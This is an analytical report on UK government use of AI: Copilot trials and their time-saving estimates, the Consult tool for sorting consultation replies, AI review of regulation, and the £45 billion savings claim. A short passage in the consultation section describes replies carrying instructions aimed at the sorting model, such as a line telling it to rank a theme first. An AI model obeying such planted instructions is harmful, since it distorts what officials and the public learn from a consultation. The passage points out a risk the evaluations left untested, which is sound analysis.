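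i.AI gave up Redbox because departments could by then buy much the same thing. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, so staff don't have to move a document to another program. The tax authority, HMRC, bought 32,000 licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Its staff had to complete a 90-minute training session before they could use one.

The Treasury kept its own tool, HMT-GPT, alongside Copilot. Officials, ministers and their political advisers can use both, but the Treasury bars all of them from using consumer chatbots for official business. By January 2025 the department also had an AI tool for sorting incoming correspondence.

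The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) adapted the Redbox code to build its own tool, DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department got its own copy of Redbox running within a month in 2024, then changed it so much that it needed a new name. DBT Assist offers tools for particular jobs instead of a blank chat box. One of them, the Submissions Checker, looks for unclear arguments and weak evidence in a paper before it goes to a minister. A policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes". Officials still write the papers themselves, and using AI to check them is close to how ministers say officials use it on draft legislation.

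*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Thomas, 2025) reports that the department was already evaluating its version of Redbox in April 2025. But Dennen and Chernbumroong's post gives no figures for the mistakes the checker catches or the good sentences it wrongly flags.

Baroness Smith of Basildon wrote in April 2025 that government staff had AI tools to help draft replies to written parliamentary questions, and that policy officials reviewed every reply before a minister signed it off (Parallel Parliament). Some MPs' offices use ChatGPT for their letters, so AI has probably already written the first drafts on both sides of some exchanges between MPs and departments.

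### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known figure about AI in the civil service is that Copilot saves each user 26 minutes a day. It comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covers a trial in 12 organisations from the end of September to the end of December 2024. About 20,000 staff received licences.

Towards the end of the trial, users reported in a survey how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing a band from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the 7,115 replies. Nobody timed any work, and there was no comparison group to show how long similar people without Copilot took over the same tasks.

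The yearly figure follows from the daily one. The government didn't spell out its assumptions, but 230 working days of seven and a half hours give about the right answer:

26 minutes × 230 days = 5,980 minutes, or just under 100 hours

100 hours ÷ 7.5 hours a day = about 13 days

The 13 days are working days, so they come to more than two and a half working weeks. The government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, understated this as "nearly 2 working weeks", probably because somebody treated the 13 days as calendar days.

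The press release also said that the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back. That figure seems to be 13 days multiplied by 20,000 people, divided by 230. But only about a third of the 20,000 had answered the survey, and in any given month about a fifth of licence holders didn't use Copilot at all. If that fifth saved nothing and the respondents were typical of everyone else, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes and the total to about 900 years. Both would fall further if keen users were more likely to reply, which seems quite probable.

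The trial's survey is good evidence that people liked Copilot, since 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. It is a weak measure of time saved, because most people can't say accurately how long an email would have taken them to write without Copilot. Ministers were therefore too generous when they told Parliament, on the day the findings came out, that the trial had used "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025).

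In the survey, users said Copilot saved them the most time on drafting documents, at 24 minutes, while 17% noticed no clear saving. Policy teams found that it handled nuance and sources with conflicting opinions poorly. That is a serious weakness in a tool for writing advice to ministers, because conflicting opinions are often why a minister has to decide.

### What the business department measured

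The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) took part in the same trial and studied the use of its own 1,000 licences much more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is based mainly on diaries. For one week in November 2024, staff recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

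In the diaries, people also recorded whether they had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time as lost. For example, an official who spent half an hour making a picture for a slide, and wouldn't have made one without Copilot, would count as losing half an hour, even if drawing it by hand would have taken all afternoon.

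This adjustment greatly reduced the time saved on some tasks. Generating images went from saving an average of 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, and the saving on presentations disappeared. The saving on editing documents fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, so people mostly used the drafts and would have had to write them anyway.

Multiplying each task's adjusted saving by the number of times staff recorded it gives a total of roughly 610 hours for 300 people in a week, or about 24 minutes per person per working day. This is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, although the department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments. The similarity makes it less likely that the cross-government figure was an accident of how the survey was worded, but people may have overestimated their savings in both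 cases.

The diary keepers were probably also heavier users than most. Licence holders across the department averaged just over one Copilot action per working day, according to Microsoft's data. The diary keepers recorded almost one task a day, and a single task can take several prompts.

To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do invented tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Some analysed a dataset and presented the results on a slide, while the others compared two reports and wrote an email about them. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot then scored the work from 1 to 5.

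| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Each group had only two or three people, so one slow reader could change any of these numbers a lot. The difference for summaries was still large, as people with Copilot finished in under a third of the time and did better work. Diary keepers believed that Copilot saved them more than half an hour on data analysis, but the people the researchers watched using it in Excel were slower and made more mistakes than those without it. If that holds more widely, staff can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, as well as about how much.

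Time alone is a poor measure, as the slide task shows. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy. A manager who has to redo such a slide will easily spend more than eight minutes on it.

The department said it found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. But productivity wasn't a key aim of the study and the researchers collected little data on it, so they could well have missed a real gain. They asked a handful of colleagues without licences, who hadn't noticed any improvement in the people around them. Some users said they had put the time into more strategic work, and others into training or a lunchtime walk, so the time saved didn't always go into producing more work.

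DBT gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, who should have been similar on average to the colleagues who missed out. Comparing the two groups' work would have removed most of the bias caused by keen volunteers. But the department collected no diaries from the people who missed out, and only 18% of the diaries it received came from the randomly chosen users.

Users' experiences of Copilot also varied widely. Neurodivergent staff were more satisfied with it than others, and one user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". Staff whose first language wasn't English also described large benefits. People in legal and policy roles found it less suitable, partly because in legal text "it's important that every word is right". Parliamentary drafters have been similarly cautious, though these users were judging a tool from late 2024.

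### A trial with a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 staff who used Copilot with 2,535 who didn't, all surveyed in early 2025. Its main finding is that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

DWP's figure of 19 minutes is the average daily saving for each of eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier figure of 26 minutes. The estimates range from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and add up to more than two and a half hours a day. Only 30% of the users said that Copilot saved them even one hour, so the estimates for individual tasks are probably too high.

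DWP estimated that Copilot saved staff 25 minutes a day on writing emails. Alan Turing Institute research, which the government cited in its press release, found that civil servants spend only about 30 minutes a day on email in total. DWP's staff may write more than most, but it is hard to believe that Copilot cut their email time by five-sixths. In DBT's observed sessions, the average difference was 13 seconds an email.

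The 19-minute estimate also depends heavily on adjusting for how interested people had already been in AI. The unadjusted difference between users and non-users was 10 minutes, and adjusting for grade, age, job and health raised it only to 11 or 12. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19. The analysts' explanation is that enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks in the first place, so the simple comparison understates the time Copilot saves them.

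That could be right, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave out licences first come, first served, often on a manager's or colleague's recommendation, and asked people about their earlier interest only after they had used Copilot for months. People who enjoyed using it may well have remembered being keener at the start than they were. DWP analysts acknowledge this problem and add that users may have exaggerated how much time they saved because they wanted to keep their licences. The survey went out about a month before the trial ended, when 77% of users were "extremely interested" in an extension.

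None of these studies reliably measures how many minutes Copilot saved. Together, they make it likely that it saved regular users some time on drafting and summarising in late 2024, but the average across everyone with a licence was probably less than 26 minutes a day. The models available in late 2026 are far better, particularly at working with data, so the savings could be larger now. They could also be larger for different tasks, because officials can now delegate a whole piece of research, whereas in 2024 it made sense to ask for a paragraph.

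### Checking, quality and the reader's time

AI may save time for the person who writes a document, but someone still has to check it and other people have to read it.

Checking Copilot's work can take as much time as using it saved. One DWP user checked that its results were relevant, and concluded that it would have been better to do the job by hand from the start. At DBT, people said that using Copilot made checking take longer in 30% of cases for slides, but less time in 51% of cases for emails. This might be because the emails contained fewer mistakes or because people trusted fluent emails more than they should have, but the diaries don't show which.

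In DBT's survey, 22% of respondents had noticed hallucinations, and several described correcting inaccurate information. Another 43% had noticed none, but they may include people who missed false statements. Some users admitted that they checked less thoroughly when they weren't going to share the result. But an official misled by a bad summary of a report can still repeat the error in a meeting or in a briefing written without AI.

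These are errors that staff caught. None of the trials measured how many false statements reached a minister or the public. Checking every document would be expensive, but a department could have specialists check every factual claim in 200 finished briefings, half of them written with AI. The other half would show how many errors officials make without it.

Good source references make checking much faster. In the cross-government trial, users who tried Copilot "agents" (versions set up to work from a chosen folder) on their own files found that the agents struggled to identify which documents an answer came from. DBT Assist cites the page, so an official can go straight to it. This helps officials catch false statements, but helps much less with omissions, because a summary gives no reference for an objection it left out.

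Omissions matter most in advice to ministers. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that a submission drafted by an LLM can hide trade-offs. Suppose a minister asks how large an employer should be before it has to publish its accident figures. A model's draft might recommend 250 staff and mention that this would spare small firms the paperwork. That recommendation puts small firms' costs ahead of what their workers could learn about their own safety, and a busy official may not notice the trade-off. The minister might have chosen differently if the submission had set out both considerations.

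An official writing without AI can hide a trade-off just as well. But ministers and senior officials normally test a submission by asking its author how they reached the recommendation. An official who tidied a model's draft, rather than weighing up the evidence themselves, may have to work out the answer on the spot.

The Institute for Government also expects AI to change what ministers do, because they can now ask a model as well as an official about a subject. That could help them challenge weak advice. It could also leave them attached to superficial arguments they found quickly, and none of the trials would measure the time officials then spend talking them out of those arguments.

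The trials mostly collected writers' reports of their own time, so they would not count the time of ordinary readers. Suppose Copilot saves an official 24 minutes on a briefing, but the result is wordier and takes each of ten readers three minutes longer. The department has lost six minutes overall, yet the official will truthfully report a saving of 24. Conversely, a clear one-page summary of a long report might take its author an extra 15 minutes and save ten colleagues an hour each. The trials would record the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

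Departments could measure some of this without a survey. Ministers' offices send submissions back when they are unclear or incomplete, and the adviser who praised DBT's Submissions Checker said it helps to avoid this. DBT could give the checker to half its policy teams, chosen at random, and count how many submissions ministers' offices send back to each half.

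## AI that sorts consultation replies and reviews regulation

Ministers rarely read all the replies to a public consultation. Officials sort and count them, then write a summary that can shape the instructions that go to counsel. The government now has AI tools that do much of the sorting. It has also used AI to search old laws for duties to consult and report, and the committee that reviews impact assessments has tried using AI to draft its opinions. Each of these systems can affect which clauses get written or stay in force, although none of them writes clauses.

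### How Consult works

i.AI built Consult to speed up the slowest part of a consultation, which is reading thousands of written answers and working out what they have in common. Officials traditionally read a sample, agree a list of themes, then go through every answer and tick the themes it mentions. Consult does much the same for each question. The official record, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes a chain of LLM prompts that then ran on GPT-4o. With the officials' part included, the steps are:

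1. The model adds background to the question so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each answer as for or against the proposal.
3. It reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges these lists and rewords the themes neutrally.
5. Officials edit and approve the final list.
6. The model goes back through every answer and ticks the themes it mentions.

Suppose the government consults on making large employers publish their accident figures, and a builder replies that the forms would take all week and that agency workers would get counted twice. In step 3 the model might list "paperwork" and "double counting". In step 4 it might merge "double counting" into "paperwork" because hardly anyone else mentioned it. An official who reads only the totals would then miss this flaw in the policy. Because a consultation isn't a vote, that one reply could matter more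 than 500 complaints about paperwork.

The Department for Transport has its own tool, which deals with this problem more directly. The tool lists rare themes, called "golden insights", as well as the main ones, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Officials then read a random sample of answers to check for anything the tool missed.

### Tests against human coders

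i.AI's main measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which compares the themes that Consult ticked with those a human reviewer chose. It combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer agreed with) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. i.AI calculates this for each answer and takes the average.

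The first live test of Consult was on a consultation about regulating treatments such as botox and lip fillers, which drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 score of 0.76. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers and took a median of 23 seconds to check each answer.

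Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than the exact counts, and that the reviewers' corrections barely changed the ranking. The ranking did mostly hold, but in the question they chose as an illustration, the corrections swapped the top two themes. Theme A led theme B by 318 answers to 277 in Consult's results, but theme B led by 329 to 250 after the reviewers' corrections. In two of the other five questions, one theme moved five places.

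Two larger tests followed. One used the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence, and the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports its scores. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the other, which used a DWP consultation on health and disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers.

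| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's answer first? | F1, tool against people | F1, person against person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, blind test | No | 0.75 | – |
| Transport tool, live pilots | Yes | 0.93 | – |

In the water and benefits tests, Consult's answers matched the human reviewers' answers more closely than the reviewers' answers matched each other. The government took this to mean that Consult was at least as accurate and reliable as humans. But the reviewers started from Consult's answers and changed what they disagreed with, which almost guarantees this result. If two editors separately correct the same mediocre draft, each version will usually be closer to the draft than to the other version.

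The water figures show this. The government's press release said that Consult agreed with one or both groups of reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult because it could match either group. Incubator for AI's *Insights* gives a fairer measure, reporting that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of answers. If the two groups' rates were 64% and 69%, and at least one group matched Consult 83% of the time, then both matched it about 50% of the time (64 + 69 − 83). So nearly all of the 55% agreement between the groups came from answers where both had left Consult's themes unchanged.

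In the benefits test, i.AI measured how well reviewers agreed with each other in the first phase, but it measured Consult's main score in the second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes are easier to apply, so Consult may also have had an easier task than the reviewers.

The transport department's results suggest that people agree with the tool more when they see its answer first. Its tool scored 0.75 when compared with people who had worked without it and 0.93 when compared with people who were correcting its output. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of this large gap. In an early i.AI test on three questions, Consult agreed with a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, while two other advisers agreed with it 70% to 73% of the time.

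Still, these tools probably sort answers about as well as people do. Two people had coded some of the transport department's questions, and on those its tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. People also make mistakes that software doesn't. In i.AI's early test, the human coders skipped answers, misplaced labels or broke the instructions in 29 cases out of 1,200. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a newer one should do better. But the tests don't show that Consult is more accurate than a careful person.

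### What Consult missed

In the Scottish test, Consult was poor at detecting answers that didn't fit any theme on the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some of these respondents had given a reason, and without a reviewer the analysis would have recorded that they hadn't.

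The officials were partly at fault. When they reviewed the "Other" answers, they found that Consult's original long list of themes had covered most of them, and they wished they had changed the list less. They had also found approving the themes exhausting, and said each round was as hard as the last. In the benefits test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of answers, but that was still about 3,200.

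i.AI also checked whether Consult was worse at sorting answers from disabled people, and found no sign of it. Reviewers changed its themes for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and for 27.6% of answers from people who reported none.

The results were much less stable for replies from a campaign website about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Consult's F1 was 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer, it rose to 0.86. i.AI called this encouraging but didn't explain the jump. Replies about how losing a benefit would affect someone's life may be harder to sort than opinions about a proposal, and the score probably depends heavily on how clearly officials have defined the themes.

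### Twenty-two hours for 50,000 replies

The water exercise is the government's favourite example of Consult. According to the press release, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts needed only 22 hours to check the results. That comes to about half a penny a response for the computing. It also comes to 1.6 seconds of checking:

22 hours × 3,600 = 79,200 seconds

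79,200 ÷ 50,114 responses = 1.6 seconds

Nobody can read a response in that time, but the experts checked only some of them. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says the evaluation compared Consult with human reviewers on "a sample of responses", but doesn't give the sample's size. In i.AI's other tests, reviewers took a median of 19 to 23 seconds per answer. At that pace, they could make roughly 3,400 to 4,200 checks in 22 hours. If the 22 hours cover both groups and each group checked the same answers, the sample contained about half that many answers. It would be smaller still if a few long answers took up much of the time.

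The total of 50,114 is also less daunting than it sounds, because campaigns by four organisations produced 48,345 of the responses, or 96%. The largest, a joint survey by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, brought in 28,458. Only 1,769 responses came through the Commission's own website, by email or by post.

The Commission merged survey answers into the main analysis where the campaign had asked the same question. It considered the 970 WildFish responses separately because they followed a single template. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators, charities and others, which didn't follow the questionnaire.

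This was a sensible way to divide the work, since a regulator's 60 pages of evidence need a closer reading than a survey answer. But it meant that members of the public who filled in the questionnaire, unlike organisations, could not count on a person reading their whole response. In May 2025 the UK government had said that officials would "always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them", and checking a sample meets that promise only if the wording is read loosely.

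DSIT's record for Consult acknowledges concerns about the need for all responses to be "appropriately read and considered". It isn't clear whether a model's reading would satisfy the legal duty to consider replies conscientiously. A legal challenge would probably have the best chance if a reply made a specific, important argument that no official ever saw.

The press release also says Consult helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. The Commission describes a smaller role, in which the tool helped its staff identify key themes for the published summary of responses. Saving weeks on that summary could well have helped the Commission finish sooner, but the time saved doesn't show how much the themes influenced its recommendations.

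The government hopes that Consult could eventually save 75,000 working days a year. Incubator for AI's *Building better government* gives that figure as the entire time needed to analyse 23 million answers by hand. That is about 88 seconds an answer, assuming a working day of seven and a half hours. Checking every answer at 19 to 23 seconds each would still take officials at least 16,000 days a year, so they could save close to 75,000 days only if they checked very few answers. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking everything, but said they needed more confidence in the sorting first.

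By mid-2026 i.AI had tested Consult on 26 live consultations and estimated the savings at over half a million pounds. The time saved depends on what officials need to write. When a call for evidence on digital inclusion drew 800 responses, Consult identified the main themes faster, but the team still had to read every response to write the full report.

### Flooding a consultation

Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that the harder problem is stopping people from gaming consultations. An LLM can cheaply write thousands of plausible replies, and Schmitz pointed out that a British tool already uses AI to help people object to planning applications. The article doesn't identify a British consultation that machine-written replies have distorted.

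Accurate sorting doesn't protect a consultation from mass-generated replies. Suppose 2,000 people reply about accident figures, and 600 of them mention paperwork while 100 want the duty to start at 500 staff instead of 250. A trade group then sends 1,000 generated replies, each worded differently, asking for 500. Even if Consult sorted every reply correctly, the 500-staff theme would rank first, with 1,100 mentions. i.AI considers the ranking of themes most important for policy, but the ranking is also what a flood of replies can most easily change.

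Organised campaigns are a legitimate way to take part in consultations and are much older than LLMs. The Commission could identify the WildFish replies because they shared a template. If a campaign used an LLM to reword its letter 970 times, officials would have no shared template to identify them by, and might count one organisation's argument as 970 independent ones.

A reply could also contain instructions aimed at the model, such as a line telling it to list a particular theme first. Consult looks for themes in batches of replies, so one such reply might affect how the model handles the others in its batch. Neither the Scottish nor the benefits evaluation reports a test of this.

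Schmitz suggested limiting each citizen to one reply. That would stop most flooding, but officials would have to check identities, which may deter a worker from describing an unsafe building site. Rejecting any reply that looks machine-written would be worse, because someone who finds writing difficult may have used a chatbot to describe a real experience.

An easier defence is to rely less on the counts. The Water Commission published how many responses came by each route and noted where campaigns had inflated the numbers, so readers can discount those figures. Officials could also treat the themes mainly as a list of arguments to assess. Repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger, and campaigns would have little reason to send a thousand copies of one to a department that judged it on its merits.

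### A tool for finding duties to consult and report

While i.AI was making consultations cheaper to analyse, other parts of the government were trying to hold fewer of them. On 26 March 2026 the attorney general, Lord Hermer, announced changes in a press release headlined "Ministers rip up consultation culture". The first steps listed in the written statement in Hansard (2026) include setting a "higher bar" for putting new consultation and reporting requirements into legislation, and using AI to identify the "disproportionate" duties of this kind in current law that hold up the government's work.

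Many Acts contain such duties. An Act might require a minister to consult trade unions before making regulations, or to send Parliament an annual report on how a scheme is working. The wording varies, so a search for "must consult" would miss a section that lets a minister act only "after seeking the views of" certain bodies. An LLM can recognise both as the same kind of duty. The task is similar to what Lex does, but the Cabinet Office and No 10 built this tool themselves.

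In an answer of 1 June, republished by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hermer wrote that the tool finds duties but "does not indicate whether the duties are useful, or unnecessary". The earlier announcement had implied that AI would work out which duties were disproportionate. Asked by a peer whether any department had piloted the tool, he replied that its developers had instead tested it on a small set of legislation from several departments, where it performed with "very high accuracy", and that the government had since applied it to the wider statute book.

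He gave no figures, and "very high accuracy" could mean several things when the tool is looking for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the statute book has 1.5 million sections and 7,500 of them contain a duty to consult or report. A tool that classifies 99% of both kinds of section correctly would find 7,425 of the duties. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 1,492,500 sections, or about 14,900. Two-thirds of the sections it flagged would be false alarms, even though the tool was 99% accurate. A small test set in which duties were common might not reveal this.

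These errors would mostly waste time. A duty that the tool misses stays in force, and an official who reads a wrongly flagged section will see that it contains no duty. Somebody must then make the important decision about which of the real duties are disproportionate. In April Lord Hermer said the government expected all departments to use the tool for this unless they had "a justifiable reason not to", and that timelines and next steps would follow (Parallel Parliament).

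So departments will judge their own duties. A department knows how much work an annual report takes because its own staff write it, but mostly other people benefit, such as an MP who uses the report to find out that a scheme is failing. A report that only forty people read can look like a waste to the department, even if those forty include the committee that holds the department to account. Ideally, someone outside the department would review the list before ministers act on it. Publishing it would also let people who use these reports speak up.

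To remove a duty that has been found in an Act, ministers normally still need another Act, or a power to amend the first one by statutory instrument. Courts can also require fair consultation when no Act does. In April an MP asked how the new approach fitted with the Gunning principles, the courts' tests for a fair consultation, which include consulting while a proposal is still at a formative stage. In her written answer, *Attorney General* (2026), the solicitor general, Ellie Reeves, restated the government's commitment to identifying disproportionate duties.

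Applying the higher bar for new duties also requires judgment. Lord Hermer said that the government should consult only when that is "the most effective tool for good policymaking, including where fairness requires it", and that ministers still make the decisions (Parallel Parliament). The wider changes to consultation rules were still proposals in October, when *Policy Squared?* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) examined them for the Constitution Society.

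The two policies could have opposite effects on the number of consultations. DSIT's record for Consult suggested that cheaper analysis might let departments run more of them. If sorting 50,000 replies takes two hours, the cost of reading them is a weaker reason to abolish a duty to consult. But people would still need weeks to reply, so some of the delay would remain.

### AI at the Regulatory Policy Committee

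The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, checks the quality of the evidence in departments' impact assessments. If a department claims that a new rule will cost business £2 million a year, the committee looks at how the department got that number and publishes an opinion. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) described its experiments with AI in a December blog post.

It found AI very helpful for taking minutes and searching its archive. Staff often need to know what the committee has said about similar issues before they write an opinion, and AI tools could find relevant passages in hundreds of past opinions faster and more thoroughly than a person.

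The committee also wrote a "master prompt", a long set of instructions that makes a model draft an opinion in its style. The drafts of routine documents were acceptable, but the committee struggled to get the severity right. The model objected to everything when told to be critical and missed real gaps when told to be lenient. The right severity also depended on the quality of the assessment, which the committee doesn't know until somebody has reviewed it.

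According to the committee, AI can check whether an assessment has followed the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for comparing costs and benefits, but it can't determine whether the assumptions are defensible in the circumstances. Suppose a department estimates that publishing accident figures will take each of 8,000 employers two hours a year at £25 an hour, for a total of £400,000. A model can confirm the arithmetic and check that the department considered the option of doing nothing. But the total depends on the two-hour estimate, and a building firm that gets its workers from twelve agencies might need two weeks.

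The committee was probably too pessimistic about this, at least for the models of late 2026. A good model asked to criticise the estimate would very likely question the two-hour figure and might well mention agency workers. Somebody would have to tell it what firms had said to the department in meetings, and that a similar estimate had turned out far too low. The committee said that people were still needed "at least for now". The committee published no test results, so it is hard to say how much of the problem came from the models and how much from the prompt.

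The committee was considering training a model on its past opinions so that the model would learn the standards the committee applies in practice. It admitted that this might only produce a better imitation of its house style. It could test this by keeping fifty old assessments out of the training, then comparing the weaknesses the model finds in them with those the committee found at the time.

A more ambitious idea was to let departmental analysts submit a draft assessment for AI feedback before the formal review, so they could fix basic errors while changes were still easy. The committee asked whether this would improve the analysis or "just teach people to game the system". It also worried that early feedback would create expectations about what its formal opinion would say.

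Analysts could game the committee's model without being dishonest. An analyst whose draft gets the comment "no evidence for the two-hour estimate" could ring ten firms, or could add a sentence saying that the estimate reflects engagement with industry. If adding the sentence removes the comment, a busy analyst will learn to do that. A department could even have its own model rewrite the draft until the committee's model produces no more comments, without changing the two-hour estimate.

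Departments have always learned what reviewers like, but software lets an analyst try twenty versions in an afternoon, while a human reviewer comments once or twice and can ask to see the evidence. The committee could reduce the problem by using the tool to request the source of each important number rather than to judge the text. Its staff could then ring two or three of the firms to check.

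## Where the £45 billion figure comes from

Ministers often justify using more AI in government by citing savings of £45 billion a year. The figure comes from DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), which put the gains from digitising public services as fully as possible at over £45 billion a year, or 4% to 7% of public spending. That estimate covers the whole public sector, including hospitals, police forces and councils, and so includes far more than using AI to write government documents. Dunn's article gives the figure as a reason for ministers' interest in AI, and a reader could easily conclude that the government expects to save that much from AI-written documents alone.

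Much of the review is about government services that rely on phone calls and paper. HMRC took about 100,000 calls a day, the driver licensing agency processed 45,000 letters a day, and 47% of central government services had no digital route.

Using AI to draft laws would hardly affect the total. If each of the OPC's 50 or so staff cost £150,000 a year, which is only a guess, replacing them all with software would save about £7.5 million a year, or one six-thousandth of £45 billion.

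### The three parts

Lord Agnew, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked how the government had calculated the £45 billion. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a minister at DSIT, replied in April 2025 that the figure had three parts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

| Source of the gain | Amount a year | What the public sector would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | £36 billion | Mostly staff time |
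| Moving services online | £4 billion | Fewer calls, letters and forms to process |
| Reducing fraud through digital checks | £6 billion | Money it would otherwise lose |

The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) attributed £10 billion to fraud alone, but that is the total for the two smaller parts.

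The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials who write business cases, shows how to estimate the gain from moving a service online. In its example, an online transaction costs 25p, a phone call £4 and a letter £8. If 10,000 callers and 10,000 letter writers switch to the website, the service saves £115,000:

10,000 × (£4 − £0.25) + 10,000 × (£8 − £0.25) = £115,000

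But the service saves most of that money only if it then spends less on its call centre and post room. If it keeps the same staff to answer fewer calls, its budget barely changes.

### How officials reached £36 billion

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, explained the method in a letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 10 April 2025. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that officials started with an analysis of central government, the NHS and the police by the Central Digital and Data Office, one of the bodies that merged into the new GDS. They then applied the findings to the whole public sector. Baroness Jones had described the starting point more narrowly, as an analysis of the Civil Service with case studies added.

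The analysis depended on how much of each job counted as routine. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* gives some of the percentages, which Politico obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials estimated that administrative assistants, the most junior grade, spend 62% of their time on routine tasks, compared with 48% for executive officers and zero for senior civil servants.

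The exact method wasn't public, but the analysts probably estimated the cost of routine work and counted some or all of it as the potential gain. For example, if a department employs 1,000 administrative assistants at £30,000 each, their routine work costs 62% of £30 million, or £18.6 million. This method assumes that AI can do the routine work and that an hour of freed time is worth what the department pays for it.

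Scaling up also assumes that people elsewhere in the public sector do similar work. A clerk in a council tax office probably does much the same work as a clerk at HMRC, but a care worker doesn't, so a percentage taken from office jobs is a poor guide to how much of a care worker's time AI could save.

Clark called the £36 billion a conservative estimate and gave an upper bound of £72 billion. Adding the other two parts to each gives totals of £46 billion and £82 billion. If the first total is 4% of public spending, the second is about 7%, which probably explains the review's range of 4% to 7%. According to Computer Weekly, even the lower figure estimates the "maximum potential" gain, so it is a cautious estimate of what is possible, not a forecast.

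Laura Gilbert, who used to run i.AI and built AI tools for the government, told the committee in March 2025 that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains where old computer systems didn't get in the way, followed by many projects in which a team might work for a year and a half to save 1%, when the same people could be doing something more useful. She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the government had achieved the £45 billion.

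### What the government left out

The government did not say when the savings would arrive, how much investment they would require, or what share would be cashable. A cashable saving lets the Treasury cut a budget, while other savings free staff time for different work. Clark wrote only that the government expected the benefits "over the long term". Baroness Jones said that they would need "substantial, bespoke investment" and that a "sizable proportion" should be cashable. She promised a fuller account of the method "in due course".

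A peer asked again about the investment, the share of the savings that was cashable, and the breakdown by public body. According to Parallel Parliament, DSIT replied in May that the estimate included both cashable and non-cashable savings, and that it would not break the figure down because it was meant "to highlight the value at stake".

These omissions make the £45 billion almost impossible to evaluate, because its value depends on when it arrives and how much the government has to spend first. It would be an excellent return if it arrived in 2029 after an investment of £10 billion, but if it took until 2045 and required £300 billion of spending on new systems, ministers might reasonably prefer to spend the money on other things, such as hospitals.

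The benefits framework, which came a year later, gives the best clue to the cashable share. GDS had used an LLM to read 200,000 Civil Service job descriptions, identify more than 1.5 million tasks, and score how far current AI tools could help with each task or take it over. It put the potential gain at £6.3 billion a year, of which only £1.1 billion was "potential cost reductions" and the rest was productivity. If the same proportion applied to the whole £36 billion, about £6 billion would be cashable. That is a large assumption, because the Civil Service is quite unlike a hospital or a school.

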